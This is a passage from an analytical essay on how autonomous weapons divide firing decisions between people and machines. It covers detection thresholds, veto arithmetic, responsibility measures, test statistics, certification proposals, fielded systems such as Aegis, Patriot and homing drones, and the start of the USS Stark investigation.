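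The defenders therefore need a threshold. They engage anything that scores above it and hold fire on anything below it. Raising the threshold reduces wrong engagements but increases missed ones. To reduce both errors at once, they need better evidence, which moves the two groups of scores further apart. This separation is usually expressed as d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations.

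The best threshold depends on how common real targets are and on what each outcome is worth. Let P be the share of real targets among the objects. The four outcomes have these values:

- V_TP for engaging a real target (a true positive)
- V_FN for missing one (a false negative)
- V_TN for sparing a harmless object (a true negative)
- V_FP for engaging one (a false positive)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often real targets produce a given reading than harmless objects do. The defenders should engage when

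likelihood ratio > [(1 − P) / P] × [(V_TN − V_FP) / (V_TP − V_FN)]

The formula comes from comparing what firing could gain with what it could lose. After the reading, the odds that the object is a real target are P/(1 − P) multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Firing gains V_TP − V_FN if the object is a real target and loses V_TN − V_FP if it is harmless. Firing is worthwhile when the odds multiplied by the gain exceed the loss, and rearranging that condition gives the formula.

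*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) applies the formula to an autonomous weapon. In its main example, a fifth of the objects are targets and the second bracket equals 2/3, so the threshold is 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7. The invented values below show how much the threshold can change.

| Situation | Share of real targets | A wrong engagement compared with a missed one | Threshold |
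|---|---|---|---|
| Ship under missile attack, no airliners near | 1 in 5 | One fiftieth as bad | 0.08 |
| The same ship beside a busy air route | 1 in 5 | 10 times as bad | 40 |
| Patrol on a city street | 1 in 200 | 5 times as bad | 995 |

On the open sea, a mistaken engagement usually wastes an interceptor on a decoy or a bird, so the ship should fire even on a reading that harmless objects produce twelve times as often as missiles do. The patrol should fire only on a reading that fighters produce about a thousand times as often as civilians do, mainly because nearly everyone on the street is a civilian. Weapons control statuses are a crude way to adjust this threshold for firing. For unidentified aircraft, "weapons free" sets it low and "weapons tight" high.

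Douer and Meyer point out that a weapon's designers and its operators may choose different values. The law also restricts the choice, since a commander may not skip a feasible check of the target just because a missed engagement would have serious consequences. P is also hard to know, and it can change within an hour if refugees start using a road that only soldiers had used.

### A thousand objects

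Suppose 1,000 objects come within range of a weapon, of which 20 are hostile and 980 harmless. The machine flags 95% of the hostile objects and 2% of the harmless ones. A person looking at the same objects would engage 90% of the hostile ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that the person is no more likely to be wrong about an object the machine classifies wrongly than about any other. All these figures are invented, and the results are averages over many such batches.

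| Who decides | Hostile objects engaged | Missed engagements | Wrong engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 19 | 1 | 19.6 |
| Person alone | 18 | 2 | 98 |
| Both must agree | 17.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Either may fire | 19.9 | 0.1 | 115.6 |
| Machine flags, person approves 98% of whatever it flags | 18.6 | 1.4 | 19.2 |

The machine wrongly flags only one harmless object in fifty as hostile, but there are 49 harmless objects for every hostile one, so it attacks about as many harmless objects as hostile ones. A machine with a low error rate in a test can therefore still make a high share of its attacks on harmless objects in the field.

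If the person and the machine must both agree to fire, they engage 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, of the hostile objects and only 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2%, of the harmless ones. Compared with the machine alone, this prevents almost 18 wrong engagements and causes about two more missed ones. Requiring agreement is therefore better unless a missed engagement is more than about nine times as bad as a wrong one. Letting either fire makes sense only if a missed engagement is more than about 107 times as bad. Missing a nuclear-armed missile might be that bad, but missing a fighter on a street hardly would be.

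The result is the same whether the person proposes the shot and the machine can veto it, or the reverse. A person who can stop the machine prevents 90% of its wrong engagements, while a machine that can stop the person prevents 98% of the person's and adds only about one missed engagement. So if a machine identifies targets this well, the calculation supports giving it the power to hold fire, even in an army that would never let it start an attack. A missile that recognises only red crosses and signs of surrender would prevent far fewer wrong engagements.

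The careful person's veto also works better than a stricter machine threshold, because the person brings separate evidence. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold enough to cut the machine's wrong engagements to two would leave it engaging only about 15.9 of the hostile objects. With the veto, the person and machine together engage 17.1, also with two wrong engagements.

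An operator who approves 98% of both the hostile and the harmless objects that the machine flags adds no information about which are hostile. The few rejections prevent 0.4 wrong engagements and cause 0.4 missed ones. A weapon with this operator counts as having a human in the loop just as much as one with a careful operator.

### When both make the same mistakes

It is generous to assume that the person's errors and the machine's are independent. If both use the same thermal camera, a tractor with a hot engine may fool both. In Ray Ramos's account of friendly fire in Afghanistan, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all supported the same mistaken shot. A person may also show automation bias, following the machine's flag instead of the evidence.

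In the next table, each judge's overall accuracy stays the same and only the overlap between their errors changes. With half overlap, the person wrongly approves half of the harmless objects that the machine wrongly flags, and misses half of the hostile ones that the machine misses. With full overlap, the person misjudges every object that the machine misjudges.

| Overlap of errors | Both must agree: hostile engaged | Both must agree: wrong | Either may fire: hostile engaged | Either may fire: wrong |
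|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 17.1 | 2.0 | 19.9 | 115.6 |
| Half | 17.5 | 9.8 | 19.5 | 107.8 |
| Full | 18 | 19.6 | 19 | 98 |

With half overlap, the veto lets through five times as many wrong engagements as before. With full overlap, it prevents none of the machine's wrong engagements and still stops one correct attack, so the machine would do better alone. When either the person or the machine may fire alone, overlap slightly reduces the number of wrong engagements because the two share some of them, but the number remains very high.

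Douer and Meyer also assume that the person's evidence is uncorrelated with the machine's, and say that this may hold when, for instance, the person relies on an optical image and the machine on electromagnetic signals. An army that wants its operators to catch a machine's mistakes might therefore gain more by giving them a different kind of sensor than by giving them a sharper picture from the machine's sensor.

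### How much the person influences the outcome

Douer and Meyer propose a measure of how much a person contributes to what a weapon does. It uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Calculating entropy means multiplying the probability of each possible result by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adding up the products and reversing the sign. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event with only one possible result has an entropy of zero.

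Let Y be the machine's classification, flagged or not flagged, and Z the outcome, engaged or not engaged. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before we know anything about the object. H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know what the machine's classification was. The person's share of responsibility is

H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The share is 0 if the machine's classification settles the outcome, and 1 if the outcome has no connection with the classification.

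In the example with the careful person and independent errors, the machine flags 38.6 of the 1,000 objects and the person approves 19.1 of those. That is about half, so the outcome for a flagged object has an entropy of nearly one bit. An object the machine has not flagged is never attacked, because this person has only a veto. Averaged over all the objects, the uncertainty that remains once we know whether the machine flagged the object is 0.0386 bits. The total uncertainty about the outcome is 0.136 bits, so the careful person's share is about 28%. For the person who approves nearly everything, the remaining uncertainty is 0.0055 bits out of a total of 0.232, a share of about 2%.

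However, a person who approved flagged objects by tossing a coin would also score about 28%, while engaging only 9.5 hostile objects and 9.8 harmless ones. A person who ignored the machine and decided alone would score about 95% and make 98 wrong engagements. The measure therefore captures influence, whether good or bad. It can also give a low score to valuable work. If a machine flags 1,000 of 2,000 objects, and the operator approves 999 and rejects the last because it is an airliner, the operator scores about 0.6%.

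For their own results, Douer and Meyer assume a perfectly rational person who knows how accurate the machine is and can also engage objects it has not flagged. Such a person relies more on a better machine. If the machine's d′ is more than twice the person's, the person's share falls below 20%, and above three times it is close to zero. If their d′ values are equal, the person's share is 40% to 60% when both are accurate and 60% to 80% when both are poor, since a poor machine gives the person little reason to change their mind.

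Disagreement about values raises the share. If the machine is three times as sensitive as the person, the share stays below 10% when both use similar thresholds, but reaches 40% to 50% when the thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten. An operator who considers civilian deaths far worse than the designers did has good reason to overrule even a very accurate machine.

Douer and Meyer conclude that a rule requiring a human in the loop can be misleading and futile. A military might employ operators only to satisfy the rule, and those operators could be blamed for outcomes they barely affected. This is a good reason not to treat an approval button as proof of human control. It is a weaker reason to remove the operator, whose few interventions could still be useful.

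They also find that a human in the loop and a human on the loop can have the same share of responsibility, but only because their calculation leaves out time. Suppose the careful person in the example can examine only half of the flagged objects before it is too late. If the weapon needs approval, it engages 8.6 hostile objects and one harmless one. If it fires unless the person stops it, it engages 18.1 hostile objects and 10.8 harmless ones. Under time pressure, what the weapon does when nobody acts can matter more than the operator's skill. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a follow-up, demonstrates the measure as a proof of concept and leaves more complex automation to later work.

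### How many tests are enough

Militaries have to measure the error rates that the example assumes. Suppose a weapon has a fixed probability p of attacking a harmless object in each test. The chance that it makes no such error in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Testers who see no errors in n tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n.

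Testers need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show that a weapon attacks fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless objects. If the weapon fails once, they need about 4,700 tests in all. These tests don't measure how often the weapon fails to attack real targets, so testers need another set of tests with real targets. Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a fleet of drones that examined 100,000 harmless vehicles would attack 100 of them.

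The tests must also be independent of one another and resemble the battlefield. Three thousand pictures of the same truck on the same afternoon are closer to one test than to 3,000. The Pentagon's directive, as quoted by Deveraux, calls for weapons that work in "realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Once an adaptive enemy finds a case that the testers left out, the failure rate measured on the test range no longer applies.

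*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) explains that forces have good reason to retrain their models on recent battlefield data, but testing may take longer than building the next version. Even small changes to the training data can significantly shift a model's behaviour, so three thousand successful tests of last month's version are weak evidence about this month's. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review runs alongside development. This should catch some faults earlier, but it does not reduce the number of tests needed for statistical confidence.

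### Certification instead of control

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks the demand for meaningful human control asks too much of people under pressure. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she proposed "meaningful human certification" instead. It would apply at two levels:

1. A senior person certifies that the target is legitimate, and under what conditions.
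2. The makers and the military prove through rigorous testing that the weapon identifies its target, responds to unexpected events and respects the rules of engagement better than people would in similar circumstances.

She would also require protection against hacking and end the American policy of indemnifying weapon makers against battlefield accidents. Deveraux proposes a qualification for the people who plan attacks and use the weapons, which would extend certification to the operators.

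Cummings thinks some weapons already pass. A Tomahawk cruise missile hits a fixed, well-mapped building more reliably than a pilot, who may be tired or under fire. Certifying the weapon would not have prevented the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, because the bomb correctly hit the wrong coordinates that American planners had supplied. She therefore also wants to certify the choice of target. She judged in 2019 that computer vision was far too unreliable for moving targets and targets that appear unexpectedly. But she thought that if machines became better than people at this, militaries would be obliged to use them. She imagined a weapon that detects a child in the last seconds of an attack and diverts itself to a less harmful place, which would be a way of holding fire.

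The standard addresses Heller's complaint that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier, because it requires tests of real people too. These tests need not be impossibly large. If people attack 2% of harmless objects and a weapon attacks 1%, about 2,300 tests of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If a weapon makes fewer wrong engagements than soldiers but misses more real attacks, whether it is better depends on the values in the threshold formula, so the certifiers would have to agree on those values first.

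A larger difficulty, which Cummings admitted in 2019, is that engineers did not know how to predict when such systems would fail. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) renews the proposal and uses 2023 crashes of self-driving cars in California to show what testers can overlook. In half of the crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind, possibly after the car braked for an obstacle that did not exist. A third involved unexpected actions by other people. According to Cummings, developers had anticipated neither problem and discovered both only on real roads. The problems they had anticipated, missed objects and bad plans, accounted for the remaining 17%.

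These are shares of crashes, so they do not show that the cars crash more often than people do. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has reported fewer injury crashes for its cars than for comparable human drivers. The company could measure this only by driving on real streets, which supports Cummings's point about exposure. No military can collect comparable evidence about a weapon in peacetime, and collecting it in a war would mean testing the weapon on whoever was there.

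In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings argues that generative AI, which includes large language models, poses a dilemma because it cannot mature for use in weapons without exposure to the real world but is too dangerous to expose there. She would bar it from controlling weapons until researchers can predict its errors, and she calls for a new science of testing and for physical ranges where systems can be tested safely on rare cases. Her error rates come mostly from GPT-4 and other models of its time, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Her demand for predictable errors does not depend on those rates, because a model that fails rarely but without warning is still hard to certify.

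*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* raises a different objection, that no weapon has a single reliability score. A rifle that never jams in a laboratory may jam in a desert, though less often if a trained marine cleans it. A missile that homes on the strongest radio source may work as designed and still destroy a civilian transmitter because someone launched it in the wrong place. Certification could still work if each certificate named a task, an environment and a level of training, but a weapon meant for ten kinds of environment might then need 30,000 successful tests instead of 3,000.

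Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticise a Dutch approach that locates human control in the planning of an attack, arguing that it helps little with targets of opportunity, which appear after planning ends. Their criticism also applies to Cummings, who considers choosing targets in advance the most meaningful form of control. Her second level is meant to cover such targets by requiring the weapon to outperform people at recognising them. But a certificate gives a commander odds over many attacks and cannot show whether a particular truck is carrying fighters.

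Certification can work alongside human control. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) count tested weapons and trained operators among the things that make human control meaningful. On that view, an army could require certification for an interceptor and still give its crew an abort switch.

Cummings wants international standards, which do not yet exist, and warns that the United States has significantly cut its AI testing workforce. After almost two years of unofficial talks, experts from the United States, India, Europe and China completed a white paper on common testing practices, CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). A pass mark is harder to agree on than test methods, because it depends on how many wrong engagements a state will accept to avoid one missed engagement.

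## How weapons in service divide the decision

Armed forces fielded autonomous weapons long before anyone proposed a minimum standard for them. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the rewriting of the Pentagon's directive, says in an interview in Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have used some since the early 1980s. The designers of these weapons had to settle what a crew decides beforehand, what is left to the sensors, who can stop a shot, and what happens if nobody acts.

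Public descriptions of these designs need some caution, partly because some come from manufacturers, who want to sell the weapons. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, describe 28 systems from open sources and warn that some of the information on autonomy is vague or contradictory. For example, one think tank they quote says a human makes the final decision to launch a Patriot missile, while a psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades describes a mode in which it fires unless somebody stops it.

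### Aegis and its graded modes

Aegis is a US Navy combat system that links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Its crew controls it through "doctrine statements". According to *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, these define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. In an invented example, if an object flies towards the ship below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres per second, Aegis fires at it.

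In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes four settings:

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person does before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the objects the radar detects | Directs each engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the aim and timing | Decides whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Does more of the preparation | Takes a deliberate action to fire |
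| Auto-Special | Fires at whatever meets the conditions | Nothing, but can intervene |

A captain can combine these settings, so one rule might use Auto SM against aircraft while another uses Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which give less warning. The ship's officers and senior sailors start drafting the rules months before a deployment, and the captain approves them. Only the captain, or a watch officer the captain has authorized in writing, may activate them. When the ship reaches its area of operations, the crew first tests whether anything there would set off a shot in peacetime.

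They can run that test safely because of a hold-fire control called the Fire Inhibit Switch. No voltage can reach the weapons unless somebody inserts a key and turns it until a green light comes on. The key lets a person prevent every weapon on the ship from firing, and no software error can bypass it. Scharre watched a crew use it in a simulator under Captain Galluch, who had commanded the destroyer USS Ramage. Even with Auto-Special active, the officer on watch kept the key on red, turned it to green for the shot and turned it back at once. In another run, the crew pressed a button after launch and the missile destroyed itself in flight a few seconds later. The crew could therefore still stop the engagement after launch, as the order "hold fire" requires.

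Galluch told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months with no rules active. He said manual control "works well if it's one or two missiles or threats". But a watch has only ten or twelve people, who may also be directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off patrol boats. In the simulator, a manual engagement took well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half, and under Auto-Special the missiles launched within a few seconds.

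Suppose eight missiles arrive within two minutes and the crew handles them one at a time. If a manual engagement takes 40 seconds, the crew can fire at three. If a Semi-Auto engagement takes 18 seconds, they can fire at six. Auto-Special, at a few seconds each, can fire at all eight. A real crew can work on several missiles at once, but with enough missiles it will still run out of people. Galluch dealt with this by grouping the rules for a mass attack so that one button activates them all.

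If the crew overlooks something in manual mode, the danger is that a missile gets through, but once they press that button, the danger is that Auto-Special fires at an airliner that happens to meet the conditions.

### Phalanx and other short-range defences

Phalanx is a 20 mm gun with its own search and tracking radars, and it defends a ship against missiles that have got past everything else. Watts and Bode give its automatic cycle:

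1. The search radar picks up an incoming object at about 10 miles, and the software starts tracking it and gives it a priority.
2. The software confirms that it is a threat, and a second radar locks on at about 5 miles.
3. The gun opens fire at about 2 miles, or at whatever range the software chooses, and continues until it has dealt with the threat.
4. The gun turns to the next threat or ceases fire, and the radar goes on searching.

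A person decides beforehand to switch on this mode and can override it. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, takes about 43 seconds to get from 10 miles away to 2, so an operator has that long to notice that the "missile" is a friendly aircraft. At three times that speed, the operator has 14 seconds. Stopping the gun doesn't recall the bullets already in the air, so the operator has less time to veto each burst than to veto an Aegis missile.

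Phalanx was originally meant for fast missiles. A later version added stations where operators can visually identify a target before the gun fires. The stations are mainly for helicopters and small boats, which move slowly enough for a person to check and are much easier than missiles to confuse with civilian traffic.

Armies use a land version, C-RAM, to protect bases from rockets and mortar shells. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of an expert meeting, C-RAM's computer constantly receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and works out the zones in which the gun may fire. A commander decides when to switch it on and can switch it off at any time. Rounds that miss self-destruct, which limits the harm they do when they land. A speaker at the meeting said that nobody had reported civilian harm from C-RAM in 11 years. That is encouraging,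 but a lack of reports from a war zone is weaker evidence than an investigation would be.

Two Israeli systems decide whether to fire by predicting where a projectile will land. Israeli officials say that Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, calculates within a split second whether a rocket is heading for a populated area or open ground, and holds fire to save interceptors if it is heading for open ground. Trophy, which protects armoured vehicles, fires only if its computer predicts that the incoming munition will hit the vehicle. A trajectory is good evidence of a threat because almost nothing harmless flies like a rocket-propelled grenade. One speaker at the ICRC's meeting said that Iron Dome's success rate was almost 90%, but that it had sometimes mistaken friendly aircraft for threats.

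A weapon system can respond automatically without firing. The US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System can recommend an engagement to its operators or, in automatic mode, act by itself. According to *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, another training text, it may then fire weapons, jam the attacker's radar, or launch decoys and clouds of metal strips that confuse a missile's seeker. A decoy launched at an airliner by mistake does little harm, so a captain could reasonably automate the decoys and still approve each shot personally.

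### Patriot

Patriot is the US Army's main long-range air defence missile. According to a U.S. Army (2016) manual, its crew can set identification to automatic or manual and, separately, engagement to automatic or semi-automatic. In principle, a crew could let the computer identify each object and still approve every shot, or could identify the objects themselves and let the computer fire.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who has worked with Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, describes its engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

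An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that they had adapted Patriot's automatic logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to shoot down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Very little else flies at that height, and in a nuclear war the defenders would have tolerated almost any mistake. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets. Hawley considered its rules too "brittle" for that, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

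When Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the engagements were too fast and complicated for an operator to take part in directly, so crews switched to automatic mode. It worked well enough that the Army came to trust it, too much in Hawley's opinion.

Patriot crews had far less control over the rules than an Aegis captain does. According to Scharre, crews in 2003 could choose among a handful of modes, but engineers had written the rules for those modes years earlier. Hawley describes automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points where an operator could influence an engagement.

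During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after a Patriot had shot down a British jet, commanders improvised a way to hold fire. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This gave them time to check a target again, but if the computer was already tracking a supposed missile, returning a launcher to ready made the system fire. An officer who wanted only to prepare for a shot gave the order to make ready, and the system destroyed an American fighter.

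Turning the Aegis key to green under Auto-Special also released the missiles in Galluch's simulator, but his crew knew that it would. With any brake placed after an automatic mode, releasing the brake amounts to ordering the system to fire. It would be safer if releasing the brake also returned the system to semi-automatic mode, so that somebody still had to approve the shot. Against a ballistic missile, though, the crew might not have time for that extra step.

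### Munitions that search for targets

People who launch a munition that searches for targets have to decide more in advance than an air defence crew does, because the munition flies away from them while the crew stays beside its weapon.

A person chooses a group of vehicles, and the CBU-105, an American bomb, glides to them and releases 40 small warheads called skeets. Each skeet uses laser and infrared sensors to find and attack an armoured vehicle. According to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), one bomb can cover an area of 1,500 by 500 feet, and American forces used it in Iraq in 2003. The US Army planned a similar weapon with a much longer range, a missile that would carry six submunitions called BATs up to 190 miles, but it never fielded that version.

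Nobody can stop a skeet once it is released, because it strikes within seconds. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense who wrote the CNAS paper, argues that requiring a person to permit or abort each attack would take 40 operators for one bomb, and might lead commanders to use unguided weapons, which kill more bystanders. His argument works against a veto over each skeet, but it doesn't rule out giving one operator a veto over the whole bomb until it releases the skeets, although that would require a radio link.

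Other munitions search for targets whose exact position nobody knows. In the early 1980s the US Navy fielded an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, which it never used in combat and has since retired. The crew would fire it at the estimated position of an enemy ship. If the missile found nothing there, it would search the area the ship could have reached since the launch. A ship that sails at 30 knots for half an hour may be anywhere within 15 nautical miles, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour the area is four times as large, which makes it more likely to contain somebody else's ship.

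The American LOCAAS, a small loitering munition, was supposed to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles, more than 2,000 times the area that one CBU-105 covers. Tests succeeded, but the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it because they worried about unintended attacks, especially if it searched larger areas or for longer. A data link would have let an operator supervise it, but would also have raised the cost and given an enemy something to attack.

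CAPTOR, an American naval mine from 1979, was easier to accept, although it also chose its own targets. It lay in deep water, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of an enemy submarine. According to Work, there was nothing civilian at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. One participant at the ICRC's 2016 meeting warned that the sea is filling up with civilian research and industrial vehicles, so the first of these conditions may not last.

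These weapons attack only what matches a stored library of targets, which protects objects that look like nothing in the library. Horowitz gives the example of a school with a military radar on its roof. A missile that homes in on radar signals could still hit the school, because the radar is a real match and the missile cannot detect the children.

A munition that finds no matching target eventually runs out of fuel or falls. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014) notes that some missiles then destroy or deactivate themselves. Some sea mines shut down after a set number of weeks, while others stay active for as long as the battery lasts. A skeet is supposed to blow itself up if it finds no vehicle, and a further mechanism is supposed to disable it if this fails. Its manufacturer, Textron, claimed that fewer than 1% would remain dangerous. In 2015, Human Rights Watch investigated Saudi-led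 attacks in Yemen and found skeets that had failed to explode, some of them still attached to their canisters. It did not measure a failure rate, but its findings show that self-destruction can fail and leave an unexploded warhead that may endanger anyone who picks it up.

### Sights that delay the shot

Some rifles and tanks hold fire for a fraction of a second on almost every shot. In tanks such as the German Leopard 2, the gunner presses the trigger, but the computer fires the gun only when the barrel lines up with the sight. On rough ground, the two keep drifting out of line.

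The Israeli company Smart Shooter sells a rifle sight called SMASH that works on the same principle, and the British Army ordered 225 in 2023, mainly to shoot down small drones. It works like this:

1. The shooter picks a target in the sight and locks on to it with a button.
2. The computer tracks the target and calculates where the bullet has to go.
3. The shooter squeezes the trigger and keeps it squeezed.
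4. A mechanism in the grip blocks the shot until the aim is right, then releases it.

The shooter chooses the target and can stop by letting go of the trigger. The sight controls only when the rifle fires, and if the aim never becomes good enough, the rifle doesn't fire. Smart Shooter's slogan for the sight, "One Shot – One Hit", is not a measured hit rate. The computer checks only the aim, so if a soldier locks on to a farmer, the sight will help to hit the farmer. The minimally-just missile, by contrast, is meant to reject certain targets.

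These sights have met much less opposition than weapons that can block a shot. The soldier wants to hit the target, and the sight only delays a shot that would probably have missed. The soldier can also switch off the aiming aid and shoot normally, which matters when an attacker is five metres away.

The delay creates a new way to disarm someone. In 2015 the security researchers Runa Sandvik and Michael Auger broke into a computerised rifle from the American company TrackingPoint through its Wi-Fi connection. They could make it miss or stop it from firing, but they could not make it fire, because someone still had to pull the trigger. The worst an intruder acting alone could do was therefore to prevent a shot, though that could still endanger a soldier in a firefight.

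### Homing drones in Ukraine

Many of the drones that Ukraine uses against vehicles are small "first-person view" aircraft. A pilot selects the target and steers the drone into it using video from the drone's camera. The pilot can turn the drone away until the last moment, but only while the radio link works. Russian jamming constantly broke that link, often just before impact.

One answer to jamming was to steer the drone through a fibre-optic cable several kilometres long, which is immune to jamming but can be cut. Another was what Horowitz calls "last-mile autonomy", in which software on the drone completes the attack after the link fails. He said in 2026 that some Ukrainian weapons could do this in roughly the last kilometre, but did not say how many. The drone company Auterion announced in July 2025 that it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of that year. This suggests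 that homing has moved well beyond experiments, though the announcement doesn't show how many kits crews use in attacks.

How much the machine decides depends on what the pilot has done before the link fails. If the pilot has marked a particular truck and the software only keeps following it, a person selected the target and the drone is semi-autonomous under the American definition. Horowitz also describes a drone with a library of permitted targets, and a loitering munition that selects its own target by flying to an area and checking one image after another until it finds a Russian tank. The hardware may be almost the same in all these cases, so an outsider examining a wreck may not be able to tell which kind of attack the weapon made.

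A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre to a truck. In that time the crew could climb out with their hands up, or an ambulance could pull in beside them. Nobody can turn the drone away unless its link to the pilot is working. The ICRC's 2014 report had already noted that autonomy is attractive when links fail, but that it puts the weapon beyond human oversight until somebody restores the link.

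Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the success rate of such drones from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At 15%, a crew needs about seven drones for one hit, and at 75% it needs one or two. That gain would explain why both armies want the technology. But her work relied heavily on interviews with Ukrainian officials, soldiers and developers and was not a controlled test, so crews may have put the new software on better drones or used it against easier targets.

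Although a hit rate shows that homing prevents many missed engagements, it doesn't show how many drones followed the wrong vehicle after the link failed. A strike on a civilian van that the software mistook for an army truck could count as a success.

### What a weapon does when nobody answers

Every one of these designs needs a default, meaning what the weapon does when it receives no further instruction:

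| Weapon | What it does if nobody acts or the link fails |
|---|---|
| Patriot in semi-automatic mode, Aegis in Semi-Auto or Auto SM | Holds fire |
| Patriot in automatic mode, Aegis in Auto-Special, Phalanx in automatic mode | Fires at whatever meets its conditions |
| CBU-105 after releasing its skeets | Attacks vehicles that match, and otherwise destroys the skeets |
| Rifle with a SMASH sight | Holds fire |
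| Piloted drone without homing | Usually misses |
| Piloted drone with homing | Continues to the target |

The last two rows show how much a small piece of software can change the effect of jamming. Jamming stopped the older drones' attacks, but the newer drones continue the attack when jammed, and the pilot can no longer call it off.

When asked what a weapon does by default, people sometimes answer by saying who is responsible for it. At the ICRC's 2016 meeting, someone asked what Trophy would do on an uncrewed vehicle that had lost its link. The speaker replied that nobody should use it where communications were unreliable, and that an operator who let it keep running would be accountable. That settles who is to blame, but links also fail unexpectedly, and whether Trophy then fires at the next grenade depends on what an engineer chose.

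The weapon also needs a default for aircraft it cannot clearly identify. Hawley points out that algorithms have little capacity for grey areas. Software with only the labels "friend" and "enemy" has to assign one of them to a doubtful aircraft. Engineers can add the label "unknown", but then they also have to specify what the weapon does with an unknown aircraft when the operator is busy. The weapon may fire on such an aircraft under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight".

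The best default depends on the costs of the two errors, as the threshold for firing does. If p is the chance that an unresolved object is hostile, and a wrong engagement is r times as bad as a missed one, firing by default is better only if

p > r / (1 + r)

With the invented values from the earlier threshold calculation, a ship on the open sea should fire if that chance exceeds 2%. The threshold rises to 91% for the same ship beside a busy air route. It is 83% on a city street, where an unidentified person is very rarely a fighter.

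Missile defence and attacks near civilians therefore call for opposite defaults, firing in the first case and holding fire in the second. If a ship's defences hold fire when a missile is seconds away, the crew may die, and there is no later chance to correct the mistake. When a drone searching a village for a fighter holds fire, the army usually loses an opportunity but can look again the next day. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also supports holding fire near civilians, since it requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The difference between the two cases is smaller when the drone's target is about to fire, such as a rocket launcher aimed at a city.

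A good record in missile defence is weak evidence of how weapons that hunt for targets would perform. In Army AL&T's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre responds to people who tell him that Aegis already fires by itself. He says a hunting robot would be like an Aegis ship that its crew had switched to full automatic, pointed at enemy territory and abandoned. The two might run similar software, but a person normally controls whether the ship fires.

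A default that suits one place can be wrong a few miles away. An Aegis captain can switch off Auto-Special when the ship approaches an air route. Most other crews have less freedom. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once the military fields a system. That describes a skeet or the Patriot of 2003 better than Aegis, and it is a reason to let commanders set the default before each mission where the design allows.

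A homing drone's default could also depend on what the pilot had decided before the jamming began. If the pilot had marked a tank and the camera still had a clear view of it, the drone could continue. If the pilot had marked nothing, or the software had lost the tank behind a building and found a similar shape on the other side, the drone could fly into empty ground. This would waste some drones that might have hit their targets, but it would keep the choice of target with the pilot. Nobody could call off the attack, though, if the tank's crew surrendered in the last few seconds.

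## Investigations of wrong shots and of failures to fire

On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The Stark's Phalanx gun could have fired at the missiles automatically, but the crew had left it in stand-by. The ship never fired, and 37 sailors died. Less than 14 months later, in the same waters, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with about 290 people on board. US Navy investigators reconstructed both the failure to fire and the wrong shot almost minute by minute.

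### USS Stark

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the first investigation. The U.S. Navy (2018) later released his report but blacked out his opinions. The table combines his timeline with details from the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*.

| Local time | The Iraqi aircraft | The crew of the Stark |
|---|---|---|
| 20:58 | Appears on the ship's own radar, 70 nautical miles away | Begin tracking it |
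| 21:02 | Locks its radar on to the ship for several seconds | Work out that it will pass four miles away |
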